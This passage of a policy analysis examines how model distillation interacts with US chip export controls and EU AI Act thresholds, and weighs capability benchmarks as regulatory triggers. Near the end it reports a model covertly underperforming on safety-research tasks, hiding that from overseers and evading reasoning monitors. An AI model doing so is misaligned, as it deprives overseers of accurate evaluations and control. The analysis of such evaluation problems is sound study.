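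Companies never had to comply with the Framework's main requirements, which were due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce them and would formally rescind the rule later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS formally rescinded the Framework 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also abolished the export category for model parameters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

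Both federal rules that used the figure of 10^26 operations are therefore gone, and no other federal rule in force in December 2026 seems to use a training compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act would restore the figure if Congress passed it.

### How the chip limits work

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. In simplified form:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

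An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. An H100 performs 989 trillion, which gives 15,824. Chips usually work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so TPP is much the same at either precision. The main limit in the 2023 rules was a TPP of 4,800, which even the A100 slightly exceeded.

Earlier rules, from October 2022, restricted fast chips only if they could also exchange data quickly. Nvidia slowed the H100's data connections and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then dropped the data-speed condition, so the H800 needed a licence as well. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the aim as restricting China's access to technologies that could modernise its military in threatening ways. Morrison Foerster describes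 a broader effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, including civilian ones.

In 2026 the government relaxed the rules on selling chips to China and tightened those on using them elsewhere. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January, covers Nvidia's H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) and comparable or slower chips. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to sell these chips to China, but now it decides case by case. The chips must stay within limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, sellers may ship to China no more than half the volume they sell to American customers, and buyers must check who uses the chips remotely. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing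 Commodities*, the chips also incur a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States on the way to China.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in its third fiscal quarter. It has since stopped shipping them, and its forecast includes no more such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

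A Chinese company can also use chips outside China. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Chinese companies could still rent time on chips that others owned abroad, which the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now restricts. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, knowing that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies, needs a licence. Data centres that were already providing that much have 90 days to obtain one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,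 Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million (about 760 H100s) at one data centre or several that work as one.

### What a distiller could do below the limit

The November limit allows a rough test of whether distillation defeats chip controls. A Chinese developer that rented 760 H100s and achieved 40% of their peak speed would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second.

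| Task | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|
| Training Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 of R1's and V3's examples | About 2 hours |
| Training R1 from V3-Base | 8 days |
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 4 and a half months |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 5 months |
| Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 | 13 months |
| Reaching the former federal threshold of 10^26 | More than 10 years |

The first and last rows suggest that a teacher's outputs can substitute for chips. The developer could not train a 10^26 teacher on these machines in any useful time. But if it can buy or otherwise obtain the teacher's answers, it can train a student on them in two hours with 760 chips. No plausible chip control could prevent a job that small, and the data centre would have nothing unusual to report, since the job would look like ordinary business.

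The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader version of this case in September, in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). They wrote that distillation gives Chinese developers significantly shorter development times and lower training costs. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

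The middle rows support the other side. The student starts from a base model that somebody had to pretrain, and pretraining takes months on 760 chips even for a model of moderate size. A developer can download an open-weight base, as DeepSeek did with Qwen, but it then depends on what others choose to publish. A company that wants its own large base still needs a large cluster, and training on a teacher's answers does little to reduce that work. Companies could rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected data centres. This would suit many small jobs but not one big pretraining run, because the chips in such a run must exchange data constantly and BIS would count the linked sites together.

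The answer is less clear for reinforcement learning (RL). In Alibaba's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, distillation did better than RL with a tenth of the GPU-hours. This saved only about 16,000 GPU-hours, or less than a day on the 760 chips. The saving would be far greater for a frontier model, but according to Lambert and the Zyphra essay, a teacher helps those models least.

Chips matter again once the model has users. Suppose 100 million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day from a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 7.4 × 10^22 operations a day. If the chips run at 10% of their peak speed, which is common when generating text, the service needs about 8,700 H100s. In 45 days it uses as much compute as V3's pre-training did. A distilled student with a tenth of the active parameters would need about a tenth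 of the chips, but it would probably be a weaker model.

Anthropic's September report describes one way around even this. If Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, as Anthropic says, then they served some of their customers using American chips. This seems unlikely to work for most of a company's traffic, because the company would have to keep getting access to Claude and pay for it.

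### What developers did with the chips they had

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the best-known defence of the chip rules, Amodei argues that when training becomes cheaper, developers spend the savings on a more capable model, so the company with more chips stays ahead. He expected the most advanced systems to need millions of chips, too many to smuggle easily. His argument is about efficiency in general, but it should also apply to distillation as long as American developers benefit from cheaper training too. They benefit from distilling their own models but not from copying a stronger competitor, so distillation across companies helps the followers more than the leader.

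In a technical paper, where they had no obvious reason to exaggerate, DeepSeek's engineers attributed the size of their V3 cluster, just over 2,000 chips, to regulatory limits. This is some evidence that the rules limited a leading Chinese developer. It also partly supports the opposite view, because V3 turned out very well on those chips.

Sales figures are consistent with the engineers' remark. Chinese buyers spent $2.4 billion on chips in a single quarter of 2026, when by Anthropic's account distillation was at its height. At the $20,000 a chip implied by Amodei's price for DeepSeek's reported fleet, that would buy 120,000 chips, almost 60 times as many as V3's cluster used. The H200 probably costs more, so the real number is likely lower. Companies would be unlikely to have spent this much if they could replace chips with a competitor's answers, though it is unclear from the total how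 many of the chips went to developers of large models.

Distillation weakens chip controls without defeating them, and how much this matters depends on what the controls are expected to do. Once an American company sells access to a model with a particular ability, the controls do little to keep that ability out of Chinese models, because copying it may take only a few hours of training. They are better at limiting how large a base model Chinese companies can train, how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve. A distilled Chinese model's high score on a mathematics exam is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed, since they could not have prevented it.

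### Washington's response to distillation

Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, publicly accused Moonshot of theft. The three agencies issued their advisory in September, naming six Chinese companies and calling distillation the "core" of their strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

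This is a much stronger claim than Toner's. She doubted that distillation was the main factor, and told the Senate that it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that Chinese progress rests only on theft. The agencies wrote five months later and may have seen intelligence that she had not. But parts of their account are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Three of these, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by the end of January 2025. It updated both models later that year, which could explain some of the entries, but not why the list includes three models released after the stated period ended.

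The agencies also repeat the accusation that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out only two weeks after Fable 5. That might be enough time for a last round of fine-tuning, but not for most of a frontier model's post-training. Anthropic's own records suggest that the campaigns did happen, but these problems make the advisory weak support for the claim that distillation explains most of China's progress.

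China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory as groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

The advisory creates no new legal duties. The agencies recommend that American developers watch for accounts with suspicious usage, such as very heavy traffic from the first day, and share what they find with cloud companies and each other. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could work well against a company that cannot tell good answers from bad, but developers such as DeepSeek check solutions to maths and coding problems automatically and would discard many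 of the spoiled ones. The altered answers would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake, who might never find out.

Developers already share some information about distillation under a 2015 cybersecurity law. Toner reports that company lawyers advise them to limit this because they fear that cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law. She wants the Justice Department to issue guidance confirming that such cooperation is allowed. This is one of the easier measures proposed, and it would help because a distiller blocked by one developer can now move to another that doesn't know about it.

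Congress has considered going further with the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill that had not become law by mid-November 2026. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student magazine article, supports the bill and also calls for putting the accused companies on the Entity List, whose members can receive American technology only under licence. Hansen argues that slowing Chinese companies would give American ones more time to develop their models safely. However, American developers might not use the time that way, because they also compete with each other. Listing the companies would also do little to stop distillation directly, because Chinese companies already need licences for advanced chips, and a listed company could keep using false accounts. The threat of losing other American goods might still deter some companies.

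The new customer checks mostly cover chips. Under the November rule, data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who owns their customers, including indirect ownership by Chinese companies. The rule does not require this of a developer that sells answers from its models. A Chinese company may therefore need to hide its identity to rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia, where the data centre has a legal duty to check who owns it. If the same company buys a teacher model's answers through an intermediary, detecting it is largely up to the model's developer.

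Toner's testimony gives reasons for caution about extending the checks to model access. Almost anything that blocks distillers will also block some legitimate customers, because both send large numbers of difficult questions. If American companies have to restrict how they offer their products, they may lose business to the competitors that the policy is meant to hold back. Looking for distillation may also take staff away from looking for people who use the same models in cyberattacks. Toner warns that measures aimed only at distillation "could easily end up being harmful on net", and prefers measures such as better security for model parameters and shared reports of misuse, which also help against other threats.

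## Capability evaluations as the trigger for regulation

A law could base duties on what a model can do in tests rather than on how much compute went into it. A distilled student that matched the most advanced models would then be covered, however little compute it took and wherever its training data came from. The AI Act already allows this to some extent, because test results can override the compute threshold, either to cover a model below it or to exempt one above it.

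### Rebuttal and designation under the AI Act

Under Article 51, benchmarks and other technical tools should be used to determine whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission is supposed to specify those tools in delegated acts, but for now the main test is the presumption based on compute.

A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the European Commission. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and advises adding details such as the number of parameters and the training methods. The provider has to prove its case, and a dangerous model still counts as a systemic risk even if it has good safeguards. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments and end only if it accepts them. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

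The Commission compares a model's abilities with those of the most advanced models at the time of notification, so rebuttal becomes easier for a given model as others improve.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. These criteria suit distilled models fairly well, since "quality" could cover training data written by a stronger model. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons.

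Providers must notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission must itself find a model below that threshold and show that it belongs in the systemic-risk category. Its testing powers are also poorly suited to such models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes evaluation under Article 92 as the second of three escalating powers, after requests for information. The AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks from models already in the systemic-risk category. A small student model outside the category has few duties to comply with, so the Office may have no clear right to demand access. It could still download an open-weight model or pay for access without using these powers.

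The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by the end of November 2026. It appointed the scientific panel only in June. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions the AI Office's first enforcement actions but no designation or alert. It also says the panel was still working out the scope of its work on evaluations. A designation should become public, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

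### A proposed test for high-impact capabilities

The Commission's research service has published one detailed proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science
- MATH level 5, the hardest questions in the MATH test
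- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults
- a reduced version of MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering

They combine the scores by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which models differ most. The regulator first puts the benchmarks on a common scale, so that one with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. It then calculates the weights from a table of many models, and sets the cut-off at the score of a chosen reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models with the first four benchmarks:

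S = 2.60 M + 3.27 G + 2.30 L + 1.98 H − 5.25

S is the model's overall score, and M, G, L and H are its results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval.

GPT-4o, which Hobbhahn and colleagues use as an example of a reference model, scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four benchmarks. Entered as fractions, these scores give a weighted total of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Once the benchmarks are on a common scale, each counts for about a quarter of the total, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a plain average would work almost as well and be easier to explain.

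The results disagree with the compute threshold for several models. The compute figures for o3-mini, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | Score | Above 10^25? | At or above GPT-4o's score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 3.11 | Probably not | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | No | Yes |
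| GPT-4o | Over 3.5 × 10^25 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2, November 2024 version | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.94 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |

The model with the best score of all 33 probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta could cite a result like Llama's in a rebuttal, and the Commission could cite one like DeepSeek-V3's to argue for designation.

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their data a proof of concept with known errors. Any cut-off also produces close calls: four more correct answers among GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would have put the Mistral model above GPT-4o. The choice of reference model matters far more. Hobbhahn and colleagues picked GPT-4o arbitrarily and wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. If the cut-off had been 2.79, the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, only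 o3-mini would have beaten it, and DeepSeek-V3 would have been well below. They leave the choice to the regulator because it depends on how many models the law is meant to cover.

The proposed tests would run in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no more tests, a cutoff that would have ruled out 19 of the 33 models. The next stage requires about 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5, and only models that pass would take the more expensive agent tests.

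DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B could well have exceeded GPT-4o's score. It got 62.1% on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's own tests, so it would need only 65% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on MATH level 5 and 80% on HumanEval to reach 1.09. Its total training compute, including the base model's, was about a third of the EU threshold.

But these benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models, because they mostly test maths, science and code, where DeepSeek's examples were concentrated. MMLU-Pro and the two agent benchmarks should partly correct for this. The benchmarks could also miss a dangerous model. A small student trained only to find software flaws might fail MMLU-Pro and never be tested for the skill that makes it dangerous.

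### Thresholds based on dangerous abilities

AI companies' own safety frameworks deal with dangerous skills more directly. Each describes particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for help with new ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. A model has "High" capability in biology if it could help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" capability if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

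Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Unlike the EU's, these thresholds don't move when other models improve, which is an advantage for regulating distilled models. A distilled model that learns in 2027 to do what only the best models could do in 2026 may no longer have "high-impact capabilities" under the Act, but it would still be over a fixed threshold for helping with weapons.

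The weakness is that companies write the thresholds and judge their own models against them. The frameworks that California and New York require have the same weakness, since both states largely leave the contents to the developers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office has a similar problem, because providers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would make companies' decisions visible without dictating them. The frameworks would then be easier to compare, though a company could disclose a lax threshold and keep it.

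Governments can also test models directly for dangerous skills. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the hacking ability of open-weight models and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, Moonshot's alleged distillation of Claude contributed to the model. A regulator could act on the 81% score without settling that question or learning what the model cost to train. Removing the material would have barely changed the training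 compute, so a regulator could not have learned from a compute count that the precaution had only a modest effect.

### How far to trust test results

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which Erben and colleagues count among its main advantages, but capability tests require a model that is at least partly trained. By the time a test finds a dangerous ability, someone may have misused or stolen the model. If the weights are open, the harm may be impossible to undo. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November, 12 days after releasing the model. Regulators could not recall the copies by designating the model later. A law could reduce the risk by requiring tests during training and again before release. Relying on tests loses little early warning for distilled students, because their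 training can finish within hours and a student that stays below a compute threshold triggers no warning anyway.

Careless testing is a more serious problem. In the data of Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, below the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. R1 repeatedly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer, so it got 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, against 71.5% in DeepSeek's own tests. The staged procedure would have cleared R1 at the first step. Errors can also inflate scores. The same table gives the small Llama 2 model an implausible 73% on MATH level 5, far above GPT-4o's 48%.

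Comparing results with a company's published scores would expose mistakes this large. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also specify exactly how to run each test, and would use the regulator's result if the same methods gave it a substantially higher score than the company's. A low score is generally weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can fail for many reasons but rarely solves hard, unseen problems by accident. The Commission should therefore be more careful with low scores offered in a rebuttal than with high scores that support a designation.

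A company might also deliberately score low on evaluations to avoid regulation. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to limit this, since customers see the same benchmark results. They would ban training on the test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. A regulator could add hidden questions. This approach should work reasonably well for scores that companies advertise, but less well for scores on dangerous skills, which no company wants to advertise.

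None of this helps if the model holds back. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose the difference in effort, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

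OpenAI's experiment suggests a partial solution, because it revealed the gap by comparing matched tasks. Evaluators can present the same problem as a safety test, as ordinary work and as a competition, and treat the best result as the model's ability. They can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. Both methods could miss a model that consistently performs below its ability, and the second requires access to the parameters or a training service. Evaluators can easily get this access for open-weight students, but they need the company's cooperation for closed ones.

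Benchmarks also become too easy. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider one saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and they suspected in 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models. They would update the benchmarks, cut-off and procedures every six months. Saturation is mainly a problem for the EU's relative standard, which requires ranking the best models. A benchmark on which the leading models score 99% can still show that a distilled student has reached a level that regulators considered dangerous two years earlier.

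### Who would do the testing

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. The Commission was recruiting more people for the Office that summer, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, but in October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still noted criticism of the resources for enforcement. The United States is no better placed. Its government's testing division is "tiny", has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

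The shortage is more serious for some kinds of test than for others. Hobbhahn and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a benchmark should cost at most $1,000 to run and take one skilled person at most three days to set up and run. All six tests would therefore cost at most $6,000 and take 18 working days per model. Most models would need only the first test, and much of the set-up could be reused.

Testing for dangerous abilities can take far more work. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of the tasks. Such a trial provides much better evidence than a multiple-choice test, but no regulator could run one for every distilled model, and newer models were already available when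 these results came out.

The AI Office wants outsiders to do some of the evaluation. It has published a report on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. These give independent experts extended access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents, much like an employee's. This would help with weak testing and with models that score below their actual capability, because evaluators could examine internal records as well as final scores. But the workshop concerns models already classed as systemic risks, so it won't help the Office find small student models that should be classed that way.

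### Combining compute with tests

Because evaluators are scarce, a regulator could test only the models that exceed a compute threshold. The effect on distilled models depends on where that threshold is set. If it is 10^25 FLOP, testing can release a weak model from the extra duties, but a strong distilled model that falls below the threshold would avoid them because it would not be tested.

The EU could lower the compute threshold for testing without lowering the one for the full duties. It already uses 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It could require providers of models above that figure to submit an MMLU-Pro score, and to run the harder tests only if the score was high. The 30-billion-parameter student in the EU example, with 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's count, would be tested. Hundreds of providers would have a little extra work, and the AI Office could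 check a sample of their results.

Regulators could also flag models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues build on earlier research that found that general ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A regulator could fit such a line to known models and question the developers of those far above it.

Their own scores show how this might work. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored −1.80, −0.02 and 0.52. Meta trained each on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 7 × 10^23, 6 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A line between the two smaller models predicts about −0.55 for a model with DeepSeek-V3's compute. V3 scored 1.83, exceeding the prediction by 2.4 points, slightly more than the difference between the smallest and largest Llama.

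V3 would clearly have been flagged, but the flag would not have shown why it did so well. Good algorithms, better data, a strong teacher model, undeclared training and leaked test questions can all produce the same result. The AI Office would have to treat the flag as a reason to ask questions. It would also need to set a minimum score to avoid spending its time on tiny student models that are impressive for their size but harmless.

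| Trigger | 30-billion-parameter student, 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP with its base |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25, then tests | Never tested | Never tested |
| Compute above 10^23, then tests | Tested, and covered if it scores high enough | Tested only if the base model's compute counts |
| Tests for every model | Covered if it scores high enough | Covered if it scores high enough |
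| Performance compared with declared compute | Flagged if it scores like a much larger model | Probably flagged |
| Designation by the Commission | Covered once the Commission finds and designates it | Covered once the Commission finds and designates it |

The comparison requires a compute figure, but the Act does not require every provider to supply one. Providers must normally document the compute used in training and show the AI Office the records on request. The European Commission exempts models under a free and open-source licence from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. Many distilled models are released under such licences, so the Office might have no declared figure for them. It could often estimate the figure itself, since the parameters are public and many developers report how many tokens they used.

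DeepSeek added far too little compute to Qwen to become the modified model's provider under the one-third test, and Alibaba, which trained the base model, had no part in the distillation. A testing rule would therefore have to require whoever releases a modified model to submit the results. To spare the many developers who make trivial changes, it could require only the first, inexpensive test, and ask for more if the new score was well above the base model's.
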